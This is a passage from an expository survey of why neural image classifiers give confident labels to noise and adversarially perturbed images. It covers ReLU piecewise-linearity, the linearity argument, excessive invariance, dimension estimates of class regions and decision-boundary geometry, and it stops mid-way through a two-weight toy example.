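In the two-class example, confidence grows with distance because the log-odds, 2x, are linear in x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves similarly. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their other operations must be weighted sums, added constants, averages or maxima. The family includes fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

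If one notes which ReLUs are on (returning t) and which are off (returning zero), the rest of the calculation is only multiplication by fixed weights and addition. The scores are then an affine function of the input, which means a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a,

with one row of V and one entry of a for each class. The same formula holds for every input that switches the same ReLUs on. These inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and a finite number of polytopes fills the whole space. The network is therefore "piecewise affine".

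The theorem's one condition is that no polytope has a V with two identical rows. If it holds, then for almost every input x (all but a set with zero volume), the probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since it fails only if two classes' scores respond identically to every change of input within some polytope.

In the proof, the point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line as α grows. Each polytope is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the point can't return to a polytope it has left. There are finitely many polytopes, so the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

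From then on, a single V and a single a apply. Write v(cat) for the cat row of V. The gap between the cat and dog scores is

α [v(cat) − v(dog)] · x + a(cat) − a(dog).

Suppose that v(cat) · x is larger than the corresponding product for every other class. Then the bracket's product with x is positive, the constants stop mattering, and the gap grows in proportion to α. A tie for the largest product is possible only on a set of inputs with no volume, because the rows differ. The probability of "cat" is

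1 / [1 + exp(−gap to dog) + exp(−gap to truck)],

and both exponentials shrink towards zero. If each gap grows by 0.5 whenever α grows by 1, and the constants cancel, "cat" passes 99.9% at a factor of about 15.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. This slows the growth of the gaps between them but doesn't stop it, so Hein and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't detect these inputs. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs can't detect them either, because their confidence is high.

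The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each score is a weighted sum of bell curves centred on the training examples. A bell curve is nearly zero far from its centre, so all the scores approach zero together and the softmax approaches an even split. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

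(1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Kε)],

where γ controls how narrow the bell curves are and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights.

Some modern networks also fall outside the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values for each input, keeps the scores bounded, while batch normalisation, which rescales by constants fixed during training, does not. Bounded scores can still differ enough to give high confidence. The transformer ViT-B/16 applies layer normalisation just before its final scores, yet Gupta and colleagues found near-black images that it labelled with over 99% confidence in most classes.

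### Images cannot be scaled forever

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Multiplying an image by a large enough factor pushes some of its pixel values above 1, and this may happen long before the classifier's confidence in "cat" reaches 99.9%.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Even networks they had trained to be unsure about noise eventually reached 99.9%, though in most cases at larger factors.

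They also moved the scaled noise back into the cube by setting every value above 1 to exactly 1. The ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. Scaling uniform noise by 8 and clipping it this way turns seven-eighths of its values into 1, which produces a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The theorem can't explain confidence in such a picture, because it only describes what happens as the scaling factor grows without limit.

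### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues give an explanation that applies inside the cube. In a linear classifier, a score is a sum w · x, with one weight in w for each of the n numbers in the image. If each number can change by at most ε, the change that raises the score most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For fixed ε and m, the increase therefore grows in proportion to n.

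For example, a CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 numbers. If every weight has size 0.05, changing each number by the usual limit of 8/255, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by about 4.8. That is enough to take a two-class classifier from 50% to more than 99% confidence. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.09.

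Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear that changes which fool a linear model should fool them too. Engineers favour units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. To test the argument, they replaced the linear model's weights, w, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Their "fast gradient sign method" changes each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, whose units return the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

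They also altered one picture of a 4 step by step along this direction, well past the point where the label changed. Plotted against the size of the change, the ten class scores formed lines with few bends. The network labelled the picture correctly only within a narrow range around the original. Beyond it, the wrong labels were stable and the scores became extreme. So the same straight-line growth could make a network wrong about a slightly altered digit and very confident about something that no longer looks like a digit.

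### Random noise as a test

Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the classes. To test whether finding them requires a search, they generated random images by drawing each value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. They used 10,000 of these images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

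| Classifier | Dataset | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The second classifier estimates each digit's probability separately, so it can give all ten a low value. Its error rate is lower than the softmax version's but still 68%, so the forced choice among classes is only part of the cause. The linear classifier also makes many errors, so the errors don't require depth. The RBF network makes none, and this pattern fits the linearity argument well.

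RBF networks have low confidence far from their training data, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that they generalise poorly because they respond only to inputs near particular points. When the researchers tried to build deeper networks with similar units, the versions that resisted perturbations couldn't even fit their training data.

This noise is an imperfect test of an image classifier. Only 34% of values drawn from this Gaussian fall between 0 and 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues do not mention clipping the rest, so most of the values in their MNIST inputs were probably outside the valid pixel range. Because a linear score grows with the size of its input, these values may have raised the classifier's confidence.

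Hein and colleagues tested noise with pixel values in the valid range. They made half of it by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform random numbers, then blurred it and stretched its contrast. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on this noise, compared with 94.9% on test photographs. Their MNIST network averaged only 46.3% on the noise. But when they searched for changes to each noise image that would raise confidence, limited to 0.3 per pixel value, average confidence rose to 100.0% for all four datasets they trained on.

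Confidence on noise is also spread unevenly across the classes. When the MNIST maxout network was wrong about Gaussian noise, it labeled the noise "5" in 45.3% of cases and never "8". The CIFAR-10 network labeled it "frog" in 49.7% of cases and never "horse" or any of the four vehicle classes. To produce inputs that a network would assign to a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step towards that class from a random starting point, and counted a success if the class's probability reached 50%. On CIFAR-10 this worked for every sample when the target was "frog" or "truck", for 24.7% when it was "airplane", and for 75.3% on average. They conclude that Nguyen and colleagues' long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps for ImageNet, and that the regular patterns in the resulting images came from the search method.

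### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument about dimensions considers only the effect of the perturbation, which grows with n. The original score w · x also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51. A linear classifier for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes, and the change needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits was equally visible at both. This fairly rebuts the claim that higher dimension alone makes a classifier easier to fool. However, they filled in most of the new pixels by interpolating between old ones, so the experiment is weaker evidence about larger photographs, where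 the extra pixels carry new detail.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that a linear classifier can have no adversarial perturbations. In their example, each image has 100 × 100 pixels, and the left half is random static. The right half is black in class I and white in class J. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class puts almost no weight on the left half and equal weight on every pixel of the right half. Changing its answer from I to J means turning the right half from black through grey to white, and people would change their answer too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial perturbations. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that adversarial perturbations arise when the class boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the data.

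The toy classifier would still give the label J to any picture whose right half is, on average, brighter than mid-grey, even if that half shows snow, a face or a page of text. So the example weakens linearity as an explanation of adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't show that a linear class region fits the data.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) examined whether real networks are as linear as the argument requires. Its algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point along a given line where a piecewise-affine network changes from one affine piece to the next. If the network were linear around an image, the image and the copy altered by the fast gradient sign method would lie on the same piece. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line between the two crossed many pieces, and generally more than a line in a random direction did.

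A network can be almost linear along a path that crosses many of its linear pieces, if those pieces have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average error of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. If excessive linearity made networks vulnerable to perturbations, we would expect the resistant networks to be less linear, but their having fewer pieces suggests they are more linear.

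These results are strong evidence against local linearity as the explanation for the effect of small perturbations. They are less relevant to inputs far from the data. The ReLU theorem only requires the network to be affine on the last piece of the line, no matter how many pieces come before it. An image search that recomputes the gradient at each of many steps needs the scores to keep rising, but not linearly.

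### Features that the classifier ignores

The toy classifier ignores the left half of every picture because it can classify the pictures without it. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that deep networks have the same fault on a much larger scale, and call it excessive invariance. A function is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output. A classifier should be invariant to changes in lighting or in the position of a cat in the frame. Its invariance is excessive if replacing the cat with a truck also leaves the output unchanged.

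Jacobsen and colleagues' simplest example uses two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. A classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on, which it could do by measuring the point's distance from the centre. With 100 coordinates, leaving the last one out of this calculation usually makes little difference, and they confirm that a classifier that ignores it can reach perfect accuracy. But if a point starts on the inner sphere, with radius 1, and only its last coordinate increases until it reaches the outer sphere, with radius 10, this classifier labels it "inner" all the way.

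An ordinary network discards information at many layers, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, which can be run backwards to recover the input image exactly. Its output contains as many numbers as its input. They used the first 10 outputs as class scores for MNIST and the first 1,000 for ImageNet. The rest, which they call nuisance variables, have no effect on the label. Making the network invertible reduced accuracy only slightly. It got 29.5% of ImageNet validation photographs wrong, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

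They then took the class scores from one image and the nuisance variables from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. By construction, the new image gets exactly the same probabilities as the first one for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it looked like the second. If the class scores captured what makes a picture show a particular object, it should have shown the first image's object in the style of the second. Using this method, they could produce images with nearly any content for any set of class scores.

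Non-invertible networks can have this fault too. Using an ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet, Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted one image by gradient descent until its 1,000 class scores nearly matched those of another image. The adjusted image still showed its original content.

Any classifier must give the same scores to a huge number of images, since it reduces thousands of numbers to a few. That would be harmless if those images differed only in things like lighting and position. The MNIST results show more directly that the network left out information about the class. The nuisance variables, which are the part of the output that the network did not use for its answer, were enough to identify the digit. A second classifier trained only on them got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.39% for the class scores.

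Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss. Minimising it makes the class scores informative about the label on the training data. Once a few features are enough for that, the loss does little to make the network use others that carry the same information. This would explain why AlexNet classified red stitching on white as a baseball.

They tested this diagnosis by adding an easy feature to the training data. In shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST, every training image has one extra pixel whose position identifies the digit. The test images lack this pixel. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training images but got 73.8% of the test images wrong, although the digits were just as legible. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one in the test, and the error rate rose to 87.8%.

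If the loss causes the problem, changing it should help. Jacobsen and colleagues added a second classifier that predicts the label from the nuisance variables, and trained the network to make it fail, which forces information about the digit into the class scores. On ordinary MNIST, the error rate for predicting the digit from the nuisance variables then rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, and mixing two images changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. With the invertible network on shiftMNIST, errors fell from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel version and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture version. The loss therefore seems to be a cause of the problem, but changing it still leaves many errors.

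Excessive invariance explains confident errors that the linearity argument doesn't cover. If a network's output doesn't depend on certain features, one can start from a confidently labelled photograph and change those features without lowering the confidence. The scores don't need to grow along a line for this to happen. The result may be a realistic picture of another object, as in most of these experiments, or it may not resemble anything.

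Making a network less sensitive to small input changes can worsen this problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their label under small perturbations are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the predicted label. Such training teaches the classifier to ignore every sufficiently small change, including the few that alter the true class.

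## How much larger is the class region than the set of real images?

Comparing the volumes of the two sets gives no useful answer. If photographs of cats fill fewer than 3,072 dimensions, their volume is zero, and any class region is infinitely larger. Salvatore and colleagues therefore compared the number of dimensions. They drew samples from a network's high-confidence region for each class, estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over, and did the same for real photographs of that class.

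Each estimate used up to a million samples, each from a separate gradient search that started from uniform noise and stopped once the probability of the class passed 0.9. The plain search didn't work for some networks, mostly the more robust ones, so their searches added momentum (a tendency to keep moving in the same direction) or a little noise to the steps. The search still failed for two combinations of network and class.

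### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of points spreads over different directions. One first computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together across the samples. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

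If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, PR equals k. If the variances are 6, 3 and 1, PR is 10² / (36 + 9 + 1), or about 2.2, because most of the variation is in two directions. Adding a hundred more directions with a variance of 0.01 each raises PR only to about 2.6, so small variances add little to PR even when there are many of them. PR also doesn't account for curvature. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but points spread evenly around it have a PR of 2.

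The two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate looks at small neighbourhoods instead. For each sample, one finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the samples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the probability that μ is below a given value m is

F(m) = 1 − m^(−d).

In two dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the nearest for about 83% of samples, since 1.1^(−2) ≈ 0.83. This share falls to 15% in 20 dimensions and is nearly zero in 200. The method picks the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of the two distances.

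The number of samples needed for the 2NN estimate grows exponentially with d, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. For the networks' regions, the estimate was still rising at a million samples, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, so Salvatore and colleagues treat these estimates as lower bounds.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that measured PR also depends strongly on sample size. This matters here because CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class. However, the bias from limited sampling is small when the true PR is far below the number of samples, so it can't explain a low PR for photographs.

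### Dimensions of standard and robust networks

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the high-confidence regions had a participation ratio (PR) of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of one class had a PR of about 10 and a two-nearest-neighbor (2NN) dimension of about 24. The table lists approximate PRs for both datasets.

| Set of images | Numbers per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
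| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | 10 |
| Regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 250 |
| Regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | 20 |
| Regions of a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The ImageNet experiments used nine classes and a lower threshold of 0.8, because searches in so many dimensions take a lot of computation.

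Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. For CLIP, the high-confidence region contains the images whose cosine similarity to a given caption is above 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", they estimated that this region has about 135,000 dimensions, and images sampled from it looked like noise. The caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which describes no real image, gave much the same result.

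The difference in size between the class region and the set of real images has been called "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. For example, a set with ten distinguishable positions along each of 20 dimensions contains 10²⁰ distinguishable images, and one with 3,060 such dimensions contains 10³⁰⁶⁰.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a strong attack, which here could change each number in the image by at most the usual 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions, by both estimates. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

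The samples also became recognisable, but only at the highest robust accuracies. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had class regions with PRs from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog), and all its samples looked like noise. At 60%, the dog and horse samples were recognisable, with PRs of 307 and 289. At 71%, the deer samples were recognisable too, and the PRs were 140 for horse, 133 for dog and 80 for deer. Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye and don't report a test with other people.

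Even the most robust networks' regions resemble the set of photographs only slightly. Photographs vary mostly in broad patches of light and colour, and much less in fine detail. Samples from standard networks vary about equally at every scale, like white noise, and samples from robust networks fall in between. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the directions in which the samples vary most with those in which photographs do. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and barely greater for the most robust ones. The robust networks' samples spread over fewer directions, but mostly not the ones in which photographs vary.

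### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial perturbations exist because class regions have so many dimensions. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it should pass close to any picture, including a photograph of a truck, so a small change to that photograph could make the classifier confidently label it "cat".

They support this with a simple model, in which a region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of D = 3,072 dimensions. Take a random image x₀ and the ellipsoid's centre c, both drawn uniformly from the cube. Each of their coordinates has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and getting from x₀ to the ellipsoid means covering the whole difference in each of those, which adds (D − d)/6 to the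 squared distance. In the other d directions, x₀ and c are about √(d/6) apart, and the ellipsoid covers part of the gap. If R is the root mean square of its half-widths (the distances from the centre to the surface along each axis), then

squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})².

With d = 20 and half-widths large enough to make the second term zero, the result is about 509, close to the average squared distance between two random points, 512. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the result depends only on R. If the region's points vary as much as uniform noise, R is 16 and the squared distance is about 44.

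In the model, a region must be both wide and high-dimensional to be close to everything. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 0.1 is about 507 away, almost as far as the 20-dimensional one.

The measured distances follow the predicted trend. Salvatore and colleagues recorded how far each search moved from its starting noise to reach the region. The average squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional ones. For the truck class, they also started searches from photographs of other classes. Those distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked the distances from noise.

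The model's maximum is 512, so it can't produce a value of 600. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the searches end at images with extreme pixel values. The average squared distance from uniform noise is 1,024 for an image of only zeros and ones, but 256 for a plain mid-grey image. A gradient search also doesn't take the shortest route to the region, so all these distances are upper bounds.

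The distances are also hard to link to robust accuracy because of their scale. A change of 8/255 to every number has a squared length of only about 3. If the regions of the most robust networks were 600 away from photographs, no attack within that limit could reach them. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still mislabels about 29% of test images, some of them before any attack. An attack only has to push the image just over a class boundary, not all the way to 0.9 confidence.

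### How the starting point affects the estimates

Strictly, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions, because even the most robust network's regions have some thickness in every direction. An estimate of 250 or 3,060 therefore describes the spread of a sample of points, and that spread depends on the method used to search for them.

The newsletter Mind the Manifold makes this objection in an informal review of the paper. Its author repeated the searches, starting from images of a single colour instead of noise, and the estimates for the network's region fell to about 3 for PR and 13 for 2NN. The author claims only that both methods are extremely sensitive to the starting point, not that these low values are right.

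If the starting colours varied at random, they could explain a value of 3. A uniform colour is defined by three numbers (red, green and blue), so a set of single-colour images has at most three dimensions. If each search moves only a short way before reaching 0.9 confidence, the final images spread out much as the starting images did.

The same reasoning applies to searches that start from noise. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, but its PR measured from a million samples would be slightly lower, about 1 / (1/3,072 + 1/1,000,000), or 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060. For images with 150,528 numbers, pure noise would give about 130,800, and they report over 130,000 for ResNet-50. The estimates for standard networks are therefore about the same as those for the starting noise alone.

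The experiment still shows that a standard network's region for any class comes very close to almost any noise image. But the case for dimension as a separate property that explains this closeness is weaker. When a region is close, the search stops early and the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. A more distant region requires larger changes, which can replace much of the noise with patterns that the samples share, lowering their dimension. Dimension and distance would then be correlated simply because of how the search works. Starting the same searches from photographs and estimating the dimension of the results would help separate the effects of dimension and distance.

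### Whether photographs are the right comparison

Salvatore and colleagues set out to compare networks with people, but they measured photographs, and people recognise far more than photographs. A picture of a cat still shows a cat when faint noise is added, and the noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. So the set of images that people would call "cat" also has full dimension in the strict sense.

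Faint noise would raise the 2NN estimate, which depends on small distances, but would barely affect PR. Stronger noise around the object raises PR as well. Mind the Manifold reports estimates of about 250 from both estimators for recognisable images made with added noise.

A rough calculation suggests that a PR of 250 is easy to reach. Suppose we shrink each cat photograph to 16 × 16 pixels and fill the rest of the 32 × 32 image with uniform noise. If the photographs' pixel values have a variance of about 0.06 and the photographs have a PR of 10, the combined images have a PR of about 250. Some of the cats would be hard to make out at that size, so this is only an illustration.

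The regions of the most robust networks also have an average PR of about 250, so the difference between 250 and 10 can't be taken as the gap between these networks and people. Their PR doesn't show that they match human perception either, since most of their samples still look like noise. For standard networks the gap is probably real, but its size depends on which images people are allowed to accept.

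The thresholds also exclude most real images from the regions under study. A threshold of 0.9 excludes most of the photographs that robust networks classify correctly, because these networks are usually less confident than that. For CLIP, even a good caption has a similarity of only about 0.3 to its image, so a threshold of 0.6 probably excludes every photograph. The CLIP result therefore concerns images that match a caption about twice as well as any real picture does, which makes it less surprising that they all look like noise and that even a meaningless caption has such images.

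Using one threshold for all the CIFAR-10 networks may also have affected the trend. Dividing all of a network's scores by 2 doesn't change its labels or how robust they are to small changes in the image. But fewer images then reach the 0.9 confidence threshold, and the search has to go farther to find them. Robust networks are less confident, so part of their lower dimension could come from their confidence. Setting each network's threshold at its own median confidence on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

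### Dimension is not volume

The claim that machines accept exponentially more images than people do is about volume, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure. A cube with sides of length 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions and a PR of 3,072, but it fills only about 10^(−141) of the unit cube. Mind the Manifold adds that thin tubes or scattered specks could come close to every image and still have very little volume. It guesses that the networks' regions do have a large volume, but points out that nobody checked.

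One could start by giving a network a million random images and counting how many it assigns to each class with more than 0.9 confidence. If it assigned 1% of them to "frog", the "frog" region would fill about 1% of the cube. One would learn little from a count of zero, because a million samples would almost certainly miss a region that fills a billionth of the cube, and such a region could still contain more than 10^7,000 images.

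A small region of a high-dimensional space can be close to almost every point in it. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.06 from a cap that contains 0.1% of the surface. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used this kind of geometry in a rival account of adversarial perturbations, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For any classifier on a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, they proved a bound that links the error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. On such data, most points must be close to a misclassified point, even if misclassified points are rare and fill little of the space.

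Salvatore and colleagues reply to such accounts that the dimensions of the data and the input space are fixed, while the dimension of a network's regions varies with its robustness and can be reduced by training. This is a fair point, but their evidence is a correlation across 18 networks, most of which have had some form of adversarial training. Such training changes a network's confidence, the shape of its boundaries and the dimension of its regions, among other things, so the correlation can't show which change makes the network robust. Robust accuracy also depends only on inputs near photographs, so a network could in principle be reliable there while giving confident labels to static far away. Testing the causal claim would require lowering the dimension of the regions directly, without adversarial training, and checking whether robust accuracy rose.

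### An earlier estimate with random slices

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had already estimated these dimensions by a method that starts from photographs. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. The method relies on the fact that two flat shapes in random positions can be expected to meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a three-dimensional room, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually miss each other.

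Fort and colleagues took a training image from outside the target class and chose d random perpendicular directions. They then changed the image only along those directions, using gradient steps to raise the probability of the target class. This search usually fails with few directions, so they increased d until the probability reached 50% on average. They took the dimension of the class region to be 3,072, the number of values in an image, minus this d. For a ResNet with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class region had a dimension above 3,000. So about 70 random directions or fewer were enough to get a photograph of something else labeled as, for example, a cat.

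This answers part of the objection about noise, since Fort and colleagues started from photographs and report that other starting images made no difference. But their "dimension" depends on how large the region looks from the starting image, because they derive it from a theorem about the chance that a random slice hits the region. A solid ball in this space has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. By their measure, it would have a dimension of about 768 if its radius were half the distance from the photograph to its centre, and close to 3,072 if the photograph lay just outside its surface. A value above 3,000 may therefore mean mainly that the region begins very close to the photograph.

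Fort and colleagues also found that regions have a higher dimension in networks that perform better and in networks that cope better with corrupted images. Salvatore and colleagues later found that regions have a lower dimension in networks that resist worst-case changes. Both findings could be true, because coping with blur or random noise differs from resisting an attack, and the two methods measure different things. If both are true, a low dimension isn't a general sign of a better classifier.

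### Class boundaries around real photographs

Neither method shows the shape of the class region around a photograph that the network labels correctly. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that shape for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*.

For each image x, they searched for the shortest change δ that alters the network's label. They minimised

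1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the loss for the correct class, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and κ controls how heavily length counts. A small first term means that the network has moved away from the correct answer. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the one already found, and continued until they had 50 directions, all perpendicular to one another. Every altered image had to keep its pixel values between 0 and 1.

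The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one also trained on adversarially perturbed images. It shows their accuracy after a change of a given length along the first direction, where the boundary is closest, and along the tenth.

| Length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
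| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each number by only about 2.3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. Yet for the standard network, every one of the 100 photographs had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change this small altered the label. People could see the changes from around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the standard one.

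To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them and searched along each for the boundary. The distance to it generally grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. This is good evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated pockets and do not come from sharp spikes in the boundary. It also makes the "scattered specks" picture less plausible near photographs. However, they measured only where the label changes, not how far the new region extends past that point, so the region could still be a thin layer.

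Fifty directions is less than 2% of the 3,072, and the search stopped there because of the computation required. All 100 images had at least that many, so the real number may be much higher. Because the search picks one direction at a time, its distances to the boundary are upper bounds. The distances measured along random directions between those it found are probably underestimates, because they include only boundary points with valid pixel values, and the excluded points were probably farther away. For the standard network, as few as 40% of the random directions could have been counted.

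Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary for 50 of the images, at the points found in the first ten directions. A sphere's curvature is one divided by its radius, and a flat surface has a curvature of zero. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 curvatures at each point, one for each of the mutually perpendicular directions along it. Computing them requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack where a unit switches on or off, so they trained versions with a smooth substitute for the ReLU.

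At every point, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away in others. In the standard network it curved away on average, so the correct class's region tended to bulge outwards there. The boundary was much flatter in the adversarially trained network, which fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that such networks have fewer linear pieces. The curvatures were more extreme within the ten directions the search found for each image than in random directions. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results. The training method mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images.

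Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. In ResNet-50, the wrong labels around a photograph became more evenly spread over the other classes for eight of the ten classes. In the larger network, this happened for only six of the ten. Adversarial training had moved the boundaries away from the photographs, but the classes on the other side were not more similar in meaning.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, tried to measure the total size of the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, so its "volume" is the equivalent of an area. They drew random points and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether each was within a small distance of the boundary. The share of points that were gives the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, and dividing that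 by the layer's thickness gives the boundary's volume. They measured it near the training data, near the boundary between training classes, and over the whole cube.

Among convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries between classes. The relationship was less stable in fully connected networks, whose design doesn't take into account how pixels are arranged. A smaller boundary doesn't mean smaller class regions, because a straight wall through a room has less area than a crumpled one but can leave just as much space on each side. These results are compatible with the larger regions that Fort and colleagues found in better networks.

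Measurements far from the data are less reliable. Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training, the gradient at such points was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which left the fast gradient sign method with no direction to follow. They thought this happened because the network's output settles so completely far from any boundary.

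## Are adversarial perturbations and unrecognisable images the same failure?

A classifier with only two weights can make both kinds of error. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and every real input has x₂ = 0, so the data manifold lies on the horizontal axis. Real inputs of the class "right" have x₁ between 1 and 3, and those of the class "left" have x₁ between −3 and −1. A linear classifier with weights (1, 10) computes the score

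s = x₁ + 10x₂

and gives "right" a probability of 1 / [1 + exp(−s)]. It labels all the real inputs correctly, because x₂ adds nothing to their scores.

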